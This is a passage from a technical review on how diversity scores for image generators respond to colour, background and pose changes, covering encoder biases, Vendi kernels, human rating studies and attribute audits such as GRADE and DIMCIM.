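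Bersch and colleagues examined one of these models, a vision transformer, which splits a picture into patches and then combines their information into a summary vector. In some of its errors, many patches still indicated the correct object, but the summary vector lost that evidence. DINO distances, including the DINO part of DreamSim, use the same kind of summary vector, so a new background might change the embedding even when the network has correctly located the dog.

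### CLIP

The texture bias reported in 2018 may not carry over to CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pictures paired with text. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025), which tested 43 classifiers without style transfer, cites reports of a strong shape bias in versions of CLIP built on a vision transformer. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) questions the original style-transfer test and proposes a replacement. On the new test, more accurate models made more use of both shape and texture.

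*Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (2025) measured distance most directly, by editing pictures and recording how far their CLIP embeddings moved. Mirroring a picture, warping it, shifting its perspective, or changing its brightness and contrast had little effect. Blurring, deleting blocks of pixels and randomly altering the colours moved the embeddings further. A bonus based on this encoder would therefore reward some surface changes more than mirroring the dog. None of the edits gives the dog a new pose, though, so the results don't show how surface changes compare with a change of pose, which is the comparison an illustrator cares about.

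Colour can also change what CLIP recognises. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) recoloured pictures of fruit and found that CLIP's accuracy fell from 81 to 51 per cent. The embedding of a yellow eggplant, for example, moved toward lemon. The test used an older version of CLIP and objects that colour helps to identify, so recolouring a sofa might have less effect.

*StyleComposer* (2026) tested whether colour changes move an embedding in a consistent direction, since movement along that direction could then be ignored. It rotated the hue of each picture in steps of 15 degrees and compared the average direction of movement between scenes. The similarity was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For changes of texture it was 0.37. CLIP mixes content and appearance, so its embeddings don't divide into the two separate blocks of the two-part model.

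Adding text to images is another easy way to increase the distance between their embeddings. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) found that words laid over a picture outweighed its content in CLIP's embedding. A generator that printed a different word in the corner of each picture might earn a diversity bonus, although a quality reward would probably penalise the lettering. Other weaknesses may be harder to see. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that CLIP seems particularly sensitive to image statistics at scales between fine detail and the whole picture, though nobody has yet tested why.

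### DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3

*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared DINO with CLIP by looking for pairs of pictures that one encoder placed close together and the other far apart. CLIP grouped pictures by the type of object, even when their visual style differed. DINO responded more to colour schemes and less to changes of orientation. Because these pairs were chosen for disagreement, they don't show how much the encoders differ on a typical pair.

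*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) describes DINOv2 as strong at separating categories and weak on the attributes that captions mention. The model passed a screening test on only three of 15 attributes: whether something is alive, how large it is in real life, and whether a person could move through the scene. Separating categories helps little within a training group, because every picture in the group is supposed to show the same thing.

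Neither CLIP nor DINOv2 tracks shape very reliably. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether pictures of one shape, with different textures or orientations, lay closer together in embedding space than pictures of different shapes. Accuracy dropped sharply when the changes in texture or orientation were large, so one shape in two very different textures can be farther apart than two different shapes. The pictures did contain enough information to match the shapes, since a network trained specifically for the task did so almost perfectly.

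There is less evidence on DINOv3, which GARDO uses for its bonus. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) measured how close artificially altered pictures came to real photographs of adverse conditions. AI editors came closer than rule-based effects when measured with either DINOv3 or CLIP. The comparison doesn't isolate colour, background or pose. If DINOv3 still responds to colour schemes as the original DINO did, some of GARDO's gain in measured diversity could come from colour, but that assumption needs testing.

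### LPIPS and position in the frame

LPIPS starts from a network trained to classify photographs. The human judgements behind its weights concerned small patches, 64 pixels on a side, with distortions such as blur and noise. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) points out how this measure differs from CLIP and DINO similarity. LPIPS adds up differences across positions and layers, whereas the other two compare a single vector per picture. *AffectDelta* (2026) gives the formula:

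d(x, y) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l·W_l)) × Σ_{h,w} ‖ω_l ⊙ (f_l(x)_{h,w} − f_l(y)_{h,w})‖²

Here f_l(x)_{h,w} is the normalised response of layer l at row h and column w, H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and ω_l contains the learned weights.

LPIPS averages over positions, so the distance depends heavily on how much of the image changes. Suppose a dog fills 30 per cent of the frame and each changed position differs by the same amount, c. A new background then adds 0.7c, while a different dog in the same outline adds 0.3c. Sliding the original dog sideways by its full width adds 0.6c, because both its old and new positions change. Real layers blur these boundaries, and some changes add more than others. Still, an LPIPS bonus is likely to give large rewards for changing the scenery and for moving an unchanged dog around the frame.

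### DreamSim

DreamSim's training most closely matches the task of a diversity bonus. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to make groups of three pictures from the same category prompt. The pictures varied in properties such as pose, viewpoint, shape and colour, and people chose which of two looked more like the third. The researchers kept 20,019 groups with unanimous votes for tuning.

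They then removed one property at a time and counted how often DreamSim's choices changed. Mirroring the reference picture changed the fewest choices, while removing colour, shading or structure changed more. Filling the subject with random noise changed more choices than filling the background with noise, which fits the assumption that the subject has more weight. But the subject's outline stayed visible under the noise, so this comparison mainly tests colours and textures within each region and reveals little about pose.

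Fu and colleagues also checked how well simple measurements predicted the choices of each metric. In the table, 50 per cent is chance.

| Measurement | DreamSim | DINO | OpenCLIP | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject colour, same category | 71.7% | 70.0% | 69.3% | 60.6% |
| Background colour, same category | 65.4% | 66.2% | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Overall colour, random photographs | 58.4% | 55.8% | 54.1% | 65.3% |
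| Depth, random photographs | 54.2% | 53.6% | 53.3% | 55.8% |

The rows for pictures of the same category matter most here, since a training group comes from one prompt. Colour predicts the choices better among these pictures than among random photographs. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because lower-level features have to account for more of the difference when all the pictures show the same kind of thing. Giving the same dog a new coat colour could therefore be an effective way to raise a DreamSim bonus.

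These figures are associations, however. Two dogs with similar colours often share a breed and a setting too, so the figure for colour also reflects those similarities. Depth is a rough proxy for layout, and a weak result could reflect poor depth estimates. The evidence that DreamSim focuses on the subject is also less clear in random photographs. The area covered by objects predicted 58.7 per cent of its choices, and the area covered by background materials such as grass and sky predicted 59.5 per cent. For LPIPS, the figures were 53.8 and 61.3 per cent, so DreamSim leans more toward objects than LPIPS does.

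DRIFT's gains were often larger on DreamSim than on CLIP. Extra variety in colour could have produced part of that gap, because DreamSim's choices followed overall colour somewhat more closely than OpenCLIP's did. New poses could also have contributed, because DreamSim was more sensitive than the other metrics to major changes of pose as well as colour in the example pairs that Fu and colleagues examined.

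### How the kernel changes the credit for small differences

A Vendi Score also depends on its similarity function, or kernel. One common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, define as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance d, so the formula becomes k = exp(−d/σ²).

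The table applies this to three invented sets of four pictures. Every pair is 0.02 apart in the tinted set, 0.3 apart in the set with new backgrounds and 0.7 apart in the set with new dogs. The entries are Vendi Scores, which range from 1 to 4 for four pictures.

| Kernel | Tints | Backgrounds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, 1 − d | 1.10 | 2.18 | 3.56 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
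| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.10 | 2.03 | 2.94 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.55 | 3.98 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With σ = 0.1, four tints of one photograph count as almost four distinct pictures, so a generator gains almost nothing more by drawing new dogs. Every row uses the same encoder. A developer who chose a narrow bandwidth to make the score more sensitive would remove the main incentive for the generator to vary anything difficult.

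A wide bandwidth removes most of the credit for varying tints, but not for varying backgrounds. At σ = 2, varying the backgrounds still raises the score above its minimum of 1 by about half as much as varying the dogs does. Widening the bandwidth further can't reduce that share below 43 per cent, the ratio of the two distances, because the kernel becomes nearly linear. Widening also lowers every score, so the developer has to raise λ to keep the bonus effective.

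The choice of distance in the formula also matters. DiverseGRPO's affinity squares the DreamSim distance itself. With σ = 0.2, a tint at distance 0.02 barely counts as a difference (affinity 0.995), while a new background at 0.3 still counts as a substantial one (affinity 0.32).

### Prompt-aware scores

Conditional Vendi, the score that Jalali and colleagues propose, tries to separate two sources of variety. Pictures can differ because their prompts asked for different things, or because the generator varied something that the prompts left open. The method builds one similarity matrix for the pictures, K_X, and another for the prompts, K_T. It multiplies them entry by entry (written ⊙) and subtracts the entropy of the prompts:

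Conditional Vendi = exp(H((K_X ⊙ K_T)/n) − H(K_T/n))

H is the entropy of the eigenvalues, as in the ordinary Vendi Score.

To test it, Jalali and colleagues generated ten kinds of animal with Stable Diffusion XL. When the prompts said only "an animal", both scores rose with the number of kinds. When the prompts named each animal, the ordinary score rose again but Conditional Vendi rose only slightly. This is the desired result, since the prompts, not the generator, had supplied the variety. Jalali and colleagues attribute the slight rise to backgrounds and other details that the prompts didn't specify.

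In another example, one set shows many breeds of dog and bird under similar prompts, and the other shows the same dog and bird in scenes that the prompts describe. The ordinary Vendi Score is higher for the second set, while Conditional Vendi is higher for the first. Conditional Vendi discounts the scenes only because the prompts asked for them, so it isn't a defence against background swaps that the prompts didn't ask for.

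During reward tuning, all the pictures in a group normally come from one prompt. Every entry of K_T is then 1, so multiplying by it changes nothing and its entropy is zero. Conditional Vendi becomes

exp(H(K_X/n) − 0)

which is the ordinary Vendi Score. If the prompt is "a dog" and the generator supplies eight backgrounds of its own accord, the score gives them full credit as variety from the model. Conditional Vendi separates requested variety from unrequested variety, and superficial variation usually falls on the same side as the kind an illustrator wants.

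The opposite problem would arise with T-DIG, which writes a different prompt for each picture. If the prompts had nothing in common, K_T would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Conditional Vendi would equal 1 whatever the pictures showed. The score would therefore not reflect the variety that the user had asked T-DIG to write into the prompts.

The number of samples the score needs also limits its use within a training group. In one test, the full score had not settled after 25,000 samples, and a version that keeps only the largest eigenvalues needed about 15,000 to settle. Both versions also depend on the image encoder, which was DINOv2 in these experiments. Jalali and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrarily chosen embedding can introduce biases.

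### A calibration check

The published tests cover different encoders, datasets and edits, so they can't tell a developer what a particular bonus will pay for. A small test before training could. It compares three sets of pictures that differ in known ways:

1. Choose a base picture with clear colours, such as a brown dog on grass. A grey dog in snow hardly changes when its hue rotates.
2. Make a hue set of eight pictures by rotating the colours in steps of 45 degrees, a coarser version of the *StyleComposer* procedure.
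3. Make a background set by cutting out the dog and placing it, at the same size and position, in eight settings.
4. Make a structural set of eight pictures in which the same dog sits, runs, lies down or appears from another viewpoint, with the setting and colours as constant as possible.
5. Score each set with the encoder, kernel, bandwidth and rescaling that the training run will use.

Image editors can produce the poses, but they often change more than they should. *CF-VLM* (2025) offers a useful rule, which is to modify one attribute at a time, such as colour, pose or position. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) adds an automatic check that marks where colour, edges or local structure have changed beyond a threshold and verifies that most of these changes lie within the object meant to be edited. A new viewpoint changes the whole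 picture, so a person would have to check those edits.

If the hue or background set scores as high as the structural set, the bonus does not favor new poses over that change. A much higher structural score is more encouraging, but the generator can still learn to vary backgrounds before poses if doing so reduces quality much less, as in the two-part model.

The developer should therefore run the quality reward on the same pictures. Dividing the average quality lost by the diversity gained again gives the rough λ above which each set increases the total reward. Both changes are measured against eight copies of the base picture. The set with the lowest threshold shows which kind of variation is likely to emerge first in training. If a set loses no quality, any positive λ rewards it. Methods that standardise or cluster the distances, as DRIFT and DiverseGRPO do, need their full reward calculation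 here, because a plain ratio would miss the extra reward they can give to small differences.

The developer would need to repeat the test on a sample of the training prompts, rather than one base picture, and look at the spread as well as the average. The *StyleComposer* results suggest that the same change of hue can affect two scenes quite differently, and a portrait may lose more quality from a new pose than a landscape does from a new camera angle. The developer also has to choose how strong to make each edit. A slight turn of the head will produce a smaller embedding distance than a complete change of scenery under almost any encoder, so the structural set should contain the changes that users of the generator would ask for.

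## Human studies of when a set looks varied

A calibration check shows which changes raise a diversity score, but not whether people would call the resulting sets varied. People's answers also depend on which differences they focus on. The most careful evidence comes from Albuquerque and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, who tested ways of asking people about variety before using their answers to compare generators.

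### The golden set

They began with ten pairs, each made up of a concept and an attribute, such as flower and colour. For each pair they used Imagen 3, a Google image generator, to make three sets of eight pictures. The flower sets were:

- roses in eight colours
- eight kinds of flower, all red
- eight kinds of flower, each in a different colour

They call the resulting 240 pictures the golden set, because the design fixes the right answers in advance. If the attribute is colour, the roses are more diverse than the red flowers, however different the red flowers look. The mixed set also beats the red flowers, and it should tie with the roses. (One sentence in the paper names a different pair as the tie, but that contradicts the rest of the design.)

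Raters saw two sets of images side by side and chose the left one, the right one, "equally diverse" or "unable to answer". When the question named only the concept, they gave the intended answer 30.0 per cent of the time for sets of four and 26.7 per cent for sets of eight. When it also named the attribute, accuracy rose to 82.5 per cent for sets of four and 53.3 per cent for sets of eight.

The larger sets were evidently hard to compare at a glance, so Albuquerque and colleagues had raters first record how many different values of the attribute they saw in each set. This raised accuracy for sets of eight to 77.9 per cent.

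Raters weren't necessarily guessing when no attribute was named, although Albuquerque and colleagues describe their accuracy as chance level. A rater might notice every difference but find the kind of flower more striking than its colour. She would correctly pick the mixed set over the red flowers, but she would also pick both the mixed set and the red flowers over the roses, and those two answers would count as errors. If the three comparisons were equally common, she would score 33 per cent despite answering consistently. The reported accuracies don't separate the three comparisons, so they can't show how many raters judged this way.

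Raters who are asked only which set is more diverse can credit variation on the wrong axis. In the flower example, the rater credits species when the study is about colour. Diversity bonuses have nearly the reverse problem, since they give unwanted credit to colour or background. None of the golden set's ten attributes is a pose or a camera angle, so it doesn't show that backgrounds fool people who care about pose.

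One of the ten pairs closely resembles the eight dogs. The concept is an animal and the attribute is its background, so raters are supposed to judge one animal in eight settings as more diverse than eight animals in one setting. An illustrator might want the opposite answer, so the raters' accuracy shows only how well they followed the named attribute.

The golden set is also small, so a single awkward pair can noticeably shift the averages. In one set meant to show eight different chairs, every rater counted only three or four types. The prompts had named different materials, but some of the chairs looked alike. The label was arguably wrong, which is a good reason to count what people can see instead of relying on the prompts.

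Counting ignores how evenly a set is divided. A set of seven sitting dogs and one running dog has two poses, and so does a set with four of each. A generator that changed the pose in only one image per set would get the same count as one that divided each set evenly between two poses.

### Five generators and 86 attributes

For the main study, a language model proposed pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as a tree and its species or a coffee cup and its material. The researchers removed five ambiguous pairs and kept 86. Imagen 2.5, Imagen 3, Muse 2.2, DALL-E 3 and Flux 1.1 each made 20 pictures per prompt, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Raters then compared sets from every pair of generators.

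The study collected 24,591 annotations from 20 people, including the pilot runs, and a comparison took 32 seconds on average. The paper says that five people rated each comparison, but ten comparisons for every combination of 86 concepts and ten generator pairs would require 43,000 annotations. Some comparisons must therefore have been missing or had fewer raters.

The raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, about 0 is chance) above 0.8 for every pair of generators. So once people know what to count, their judgements are consistent enough to serve as a standard for automatic scores. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and neither lost significantly to any other generator.

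### How well Vendi Scores matched the raters

Albuquerque and colleagues checked how often the Vendi Score was higher for the set that raters had called more diverse. They left out ties, so random guessing would be right half the time. The score matched the raters' judgement in about 65 per cent of comparisons, with no significant differences between encoders. This rose to about 80 per cent when the raters' counts for the two sets differed by more than four, which was true of about 24 per cent of the data.

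These figures imply that agreement on the closer comparisons was at best about 60 per cent. This matters for training because each update changes a generator only slightly. A score that consistently separates two very different generators may be unreliable for judging whether one update made the sets more varied.

Albuquerque and colleagues also found that a small gap between two sets' Vendi Scores was a poor sign that raters had called the sets equally diverse (a tie). They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen tie has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen non-tie. Guessing gives 0.5, and every encoder scored below 0.6. The Vendi Score can therefore differ substantially between sets that people consider equally varied, and a generator trained on it could earn reward for differences that people wouldn't count as diversity.

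The choice of encoder mattered more on the golden set. A vision transformer trained to classify photographs matched the intended answers best there, while Inception did poorly. On pictures from the five generators, Inception, DINOv2 and the vision transformer were among the best when the difference in diversity was large.

A possible explanation, according to Albuquerque and colleagues, is that Inception features are good at detecting nearly identical pictures, which are what an ordinary generator usually produces when it lacks diversity. The features are not effective when another property interferes, for example when "the background is changing while the animal is staying the same", which is almost exactly the case of the eight dogs. This explanation is the researchers' interpretation of the two sets of results, and they didn't run a separate experiment on backgrounds.

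None of this evidence comes from a generator trained on a diversity bonus. If the explanation is right, such training could make the score less reliable than the 80 per cent figure suggests. A bonus based on Inception would penalise near-duplicates, which Inception detects well, and training could lead the generator to vary only the backgrounds. Its pictures would then be more like the golden set than like ordinary output, and the Vendi Score could rise while its agreement with people fell.

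Naming the attribute to consider helped the encoder much less than it had helped human raters. The researchers gave PALI, a model that takes both a picture and text, questions such as "What is the [attribute] of the [object]?" As a control, they also asked it where the Eiffel Tower is. The relevant questions gave no consistent improvement, which suggests that the embeddings depended mostly on the picture.

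Asking a language model for a written verdict worked better. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two sets under instructions to count values of the named attribute and ignore everything else. It was more accurate than the human raters on the golden set. The model and the raters disagreed mainly about building styles, so its advantage may come largely from recognizing architectural styles better.

### User studies of reward-tuned generators

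A user study of a generator trained with a diversity bonus would be more direct evidence. He and colleagues report none for GARDO in the December 2025 version of their paper, and Liu and colleagues include none in their main results for DRIFT. The closest human studies concern generators that preserve variety in other ways.

*ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) uses the original generator for the early denoising steps and a reward-tuned version for the late ones. The researchers compared this method with ReFL, a form of reward tuning that they found makes pictures increasingly alike. Twenty participants cast 4,800 votes, with three people judging each pair of rows of pictures. The captions came from a test collection of 400, and the researchers randomly swapped the rows' positions.

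Participants answered the question "Which row of images is more diverse?" and could choose "no preference". An accompanying explanation described diversity as how much the pictures in a row differed in content, colours, composition and other visual elements. Separate questions covered how well the pictures matched the caption and how appealing they looked. The table gives ImageReFL's win rates against ReFL and the increase in average DINO distance between pictures generated from the same prompt.

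| Generator and reward | Diversity | Match to caption | Appeal | Increase in DINO distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | 74.0% | 51.8% | 45.9% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 74.13% | 56.45% | 73.33% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, HPSv2.1 | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.3% | 38% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, PickScore | 77.25% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 71% |

People clearly saw more variety in the ImageReFL rows, but their votes don't show what kind, because the question listed colours alongside content and composition. Someone could reasonably vote for a row whose images differed only in colour. Larger increases in DINO distance also didn't reliably correspond to higher win rates. The second-largest increase had the lowest win rate, although four results are too few to establish a pattern.

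ImageReFL's extra variety may have been structural, because the original generator handled the early steps, which largely determine composition. It ran 30 of the 40 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 35 of the 40 on Stable Diffusion XL. But this is an inference from how the method works, and the votes would look the same if only the colours had changed.

The choice of comparison model also limits what the votes can show. Sorokin and colleagues report that ReFL produced similar faces and repeated patches of light in the background. Almost any visible variation can look more diverse than that, so a generator that had gamed its bonus by varying only the backgrounds could win the comparison even if the voters judged correctly.

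*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* reports a user study of D²-Align, a method that corrects a reward model's biases and doesn't use a diversity bonus. Twenty evaluators compared it with the original Flux.1-dev and three other tuned versions on 80 sets, divided equally among variety in identity, style, layout and tone. They chose the model that best reflected the requested diversity and avoided repetitive pictures.

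D²-Align came first in all four categories, including identity with 35.2 per cent of the votes, style with 37.3 per cent and tone with 33.7 per cent. An equal split among the five models would give each 20 per cent. Flux tuned with Flow-GRPO got 8.6 per cent for style and 7.7 per cent for tone, compared with 18.2 and 26.7 per cent for the original Flux.

Separate categories are better than a single question about diversity, because more variety in tone can't make up for repetitive layouts. But the prompts within each set also varied, and could ask for a particular style or lighting, so the study tested whether a model followed varied instructions. A model could do well and still draw the same dog every time someone typed "a dog". The evaluators only picked the best of five models, so the vote shares don't measure how much variety any of the sets contained.

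The T-DIG ratings described earlier are more relevant, but they concern tuned prompts, not a tuned generator. No study described here includes human judgments of a named property in pictures that a bonus-tuned generator made from a single prompt.

### A study that could expose superficial variation

The most informative study would compare a bonus-tuned generator with three others built from the same base model:

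- the original, untuned generator
- a version tuned for the same reward without a diversity bonus
- a version that preserves variety in another way, such as a KL penalty, with the same average DreamSim distance as the bonus-tuned generator

The version with the same DreamSim distance is the most important of the three. Backgrounds may be easier to preserve than poses under any kind of tuning, so a lack of new poses wouldn't by itself show that the bonus was the cause. It would be much stronger evidence if the bonus-tuned sets had fewer poses and more backgrounds than sets with the same DreamSim distance.

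Each set should contain eight pictures made from one prompt, such as "a dog", that leaves the important properties open. The researchers would choose those properties before seeing any pictures, preferably by asking people what they would want to vary. Raters would then consider one property at a time, such as pose, viewpoint, breed, background or colour. To count viewpoints, they would need fixed categories such as front, side, back and above, since angles have no natural boundaries.

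For each property, raters would count the different values and the pictures that share the most common one. The second count would distinguish a set with seven sitting dogs and one running dog from a set with four of each. A separate group of raters would say which set looked more diverse overall, without being told about any specific property. If they chose the bonus-tuned sets as more diverse even though the number of poses had hardly changed, they would have been responding to other kinds of variation.

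The researchers would also mix in some sets with known answers, as Albuquerque and colleagues did. These would be the background and structural sets from the calibration check. The researchers could then estimate how often backgrounds influenced raters by checking how often they counted several poses in the background set.

The results could use the same recovery formula as the comparison of DRIFT's metrics. Here are some invented average counts for sets of eight:

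| Property | Original | Tuned without bonus | Tuned with bonus | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poses | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 14% |
| Backgrounds | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 88% |

In this example, the bonus would have restored most of the variety in backgrounds but little in poses. Similar recovery rates for both would be evidence against superficial variation, at least for those prompts.

The study would need a fair number of prompts, because adding raters for the same pictures mostly reduces noise about that one prompt. Albuquerque and colleagues counted the concepts on which each generator won and tested whether the split differed from 50–50. If there are no ties, one generator has to win at least 27 of 40 prompts, or 18 of 24, for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Albuquerque and colleagues' results didn't change when they cut the number of concepts from 86 to 74,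 but some differences were no longer significant with smaller sets.

With few prompts, the researchers could also miss a real increase in poses and wrongly conclude that the variation was superficial, so they should report a range of plausible values for each recovery rate as well as the significance test.

Such a study would take fairly little rating time. With 40 prompts, three comparisons per prompt, five properties and five raters per comparison, it would need 3,000 judgements, plus those for the open question and the sets with known answers. At 32 seconds each, the 3,000 judgements would take about 27 hours.

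## Attribute audits of what varies

Albuquerque and colleagues found that people can count the poses in a set of pictures quite reliably when asked to, but a training run produces far too many pictures for people to check. An attribute audit uses software to record the value of each named property in each picture, then measures the spread of each property separately.

### One entropy per attribute

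The procedure has five steps:

1. List the attributes along which the concept can vary. A language model can propose them. For a dog, they might be background, coat colour, pose and framing.
2. List the possible values of each attribute, such as sitting, running and lying down for pose.
3. Generate pictures from a prompt that leaves those attributes open, such as "a dog".
4. Ask a visual question-answering model, which takes a picture and a question, for the value of each attribute in each picture. Match its answer to the list.
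5. Compute the normalised entropy of the answers for each attribute.

If a share p_v of the pictures has value v, and the list contains V values, the normalised entropy is

H = −(Σ_v p_v log₂ p_v) / log₂ V

It is 0 when every picture has the same value and 1 when all the listed values are equally common. Suppose that a generator draws eight dogs and that each list has eight values, so log₂ V = 3:

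| Attribute | Values in the set | Entropy in bits | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | eight, once each | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Coat colour | four, twice each | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Pose | seven sitting, one running | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Framing | one | 0 | 0 |

The average is 0.46, which suggests moderate variety. If the rows for background and pose were swapped, so that the set had eight poses and seven identical backgrounds, the average would still be 0.46. An illustrator who needs varied poses would much prefer the second set, but she can tell which one she has only from the separate values.

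An audit is also a practical way to test Liu and colleagues' claim that DRIFT's extra variety is structural. If DRIFT's backgrounds had higher entropy than plain GRPO's but its poses did not, the added variety would be superficial for the illustrator.

### GRADE and the default cookie

In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) automated the procedure and applied it to 12 generators. They chose 100 everyday concepts, such as a cookie or a suitcase. A language model wrote six prompts for each concept, three with a familiar setting and three with an odd one, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. It also proposed about four attributes per concept, 405 in all. Each generator drew 100 pictures per prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the questions about them.

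GRADE computes the entropy both for the six prompts pooled together and for each prompt separately. The separate figure is closer to what a diversity bonus rewards. These are the averages for some of the generators:

| Generator | Prompts pooled | Each prompt separately |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.59 | 0.46 |
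| Stable Diffusion 3 (2B) | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 |

Rassin and colleagues say a generator has a default behaviour when at least 80 per cent of its pictures for a prompt share one value of an attribute. They found this in 49 to 70 per cent of the combinations of prompt and attribute, depending on the generator. One model drew a necktie every time the concept was a tie. By the same rule, the eight dogs have a default pose and a default framing.

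As in the dog example, individual attribute scores cluster near 0 and near 1 for most of the generators, so a model with an average of 0.5 may have few moderately varied attributes.

Much of the sameness seems to come from the training pictures. Rassin and colleagues measured the real pictures paired with captions that mention a concept without giving the attribute, and found an entropy of about 0.64. Three Stable Diffusion models given the same captions produced pictures with entropies of 0.62 to 0.68. An audit of a tuned generator therefore needs the original model's values for comparison, since a pose entropy of 0.3 is no loss if the original also scored 0.3.

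Human checks suggest that GRADE's labels are fairly reliable. Three people labelled each of 1,000 pictures, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 90.2 per cent. Agreement was 92.8 per cent on the shape of the cake in a further 1,800 pictures. GRADE leaves a picture out of the entropy calculation when no listed value fits. This happened for 115 of the 1,000 pictures. The generator had failed to draw the concept at all in 92 of them, and only three were left out because of a gap in the list of values.

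GRADE also correlates only weakly with older scores. Rassin and colleagues measured how far the attribute values in generated pictures departed from those in real ones. Across 50 attributes, that distance had a correlation of at most 0.12 with FID, a standard distance between generated and real pictures in embedding space, when both used CLIP features. Its correlation with recall was between −0.15 and −0.20. Rassin and colleagues interpret the minus sign as disagreement, but agreement would also produce a negative correlation, because low distance and high recall are both good.

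### DIMCIM and the difference between won't and can't

A generator that always draws perched birds may be unable to draw flying ones, or it may draw them only when asked. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases with two kinds of prompt. A coarse prompt leaves the attribute open ("The dog plays in the grass"), and a dense prompt names it ("The brown dog plays in the grass"). The benchmark covers 30 kinds of object and 494 attribute values, with 930 coarse prompts and 14,641 dense ones.

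DIMCIM doesn't choose a single answer for each picture. For every listed value, a question-answering model gives the probability that the picture shows it, for example that it shows a brown dog. The score of a value a is then

S(a) = (average probability of a) − (average probability of the other values)

The Does-It Metric is one minus the average absolute value of S on coarse prompts, so it is high when no attribute value dominates. The Can-It Metric is the average S of the requested attribute value on dense prompts.

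| Generator | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int, an in-house model | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

The two larger models followed requests better but varied slightly less when no request was made. Raising guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow the prompt more strictly, had a similar effect. In Flow-Int, raising it from 2.0 to 7.5 lowered Does-It from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised Can-It from 0.261 to 0.315.

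The differences in Does-It look tiny partly because of its scale. If the question-answering model is always certain and right, a complete collapse onto one value scores 1 − 2/V, which is 0 for an attribute with two values but 0.75 for one with eight. The poses in the dog example would score 0.79, although their normalised entropy is only 0.18. Does-It can compare two generators on the same attribute, but it can't show whether pose or background has collapsed further if their lists of values differ in length. It also gives a perfect 1 when the question-answering model can't tell the values apart and assigns them all the same probability.

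Applying the two metrics to one attribute at a time could help diagnose superficial variation. All four generators mostly drew perched birds by default, but some could draw flying ones on request. If a generator tuned with a diversity bonus could also draw flying birds on request but rarely did so by default, the developer would know that it could still vary the pose and that the reward wasn't making it do so. A low Can-It score would suggest that tuning had damaged this ability, if the original model had it.

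Teotia and colleagues rely more on earlier evidence for validation than Rassin and colleagues do, and their main experiments include no new human labels. Teotia and colleagues chose VQAScore because previous work had found it close to human judgement, removed ambiguous attributes by hand, and got consistent findings with other question-answering models.

### D²-Align changes what the reward model prefers

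GRADE and DIMCIM describe generators as their developers released them. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* measures one generator, FLUX.1-dev, before and after several kinds of reward tuning, including D²-Align, the method that did best in the user study described earlier. It uses its own benchmark, DivGenBench.

D²-Align corrects HPSv2.1, a reward model that scores glossy pictures too highly. HPSv2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the prompt's. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowers a glossy picture's reward, and D²-Align replaces such hand-picked words with a learned vector b.

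In the first stage the generator stays fixed. For a prompt with embedding e, the program computes

e₊ = normalise(e + b) and e₋ = normalise(e − b)

ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋), with ω = 1.5

and scores the picture against ẽ instead of e. Over 3,000 steps, it adjusts b to raise the scores of the untuned generator's pictures. In the second stage it freezes b and tunes the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps.

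If b is small, ẽ is roughly e + 2b, so the corrected score is about the old score plus a term that depends on the picture but not on the prompt. Because b was chosen in the first stage to favour the untuned generator's pictures, that term probably rewards the generator for keeping its original look. If so, D²-Align works somewhat like a KL penalty applied through the reward.

### What DivGenBench scores

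The benchmark has 800 prompts for each of four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the prompts specify | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | age, ethnicity, gender and a facial feature | average similarity between ArcFace embeddings of faces; lower means more varied |
| Style | one of 27 art styles | share of a collection of paintings that the pictures match, relative to the share that other real paintings match |
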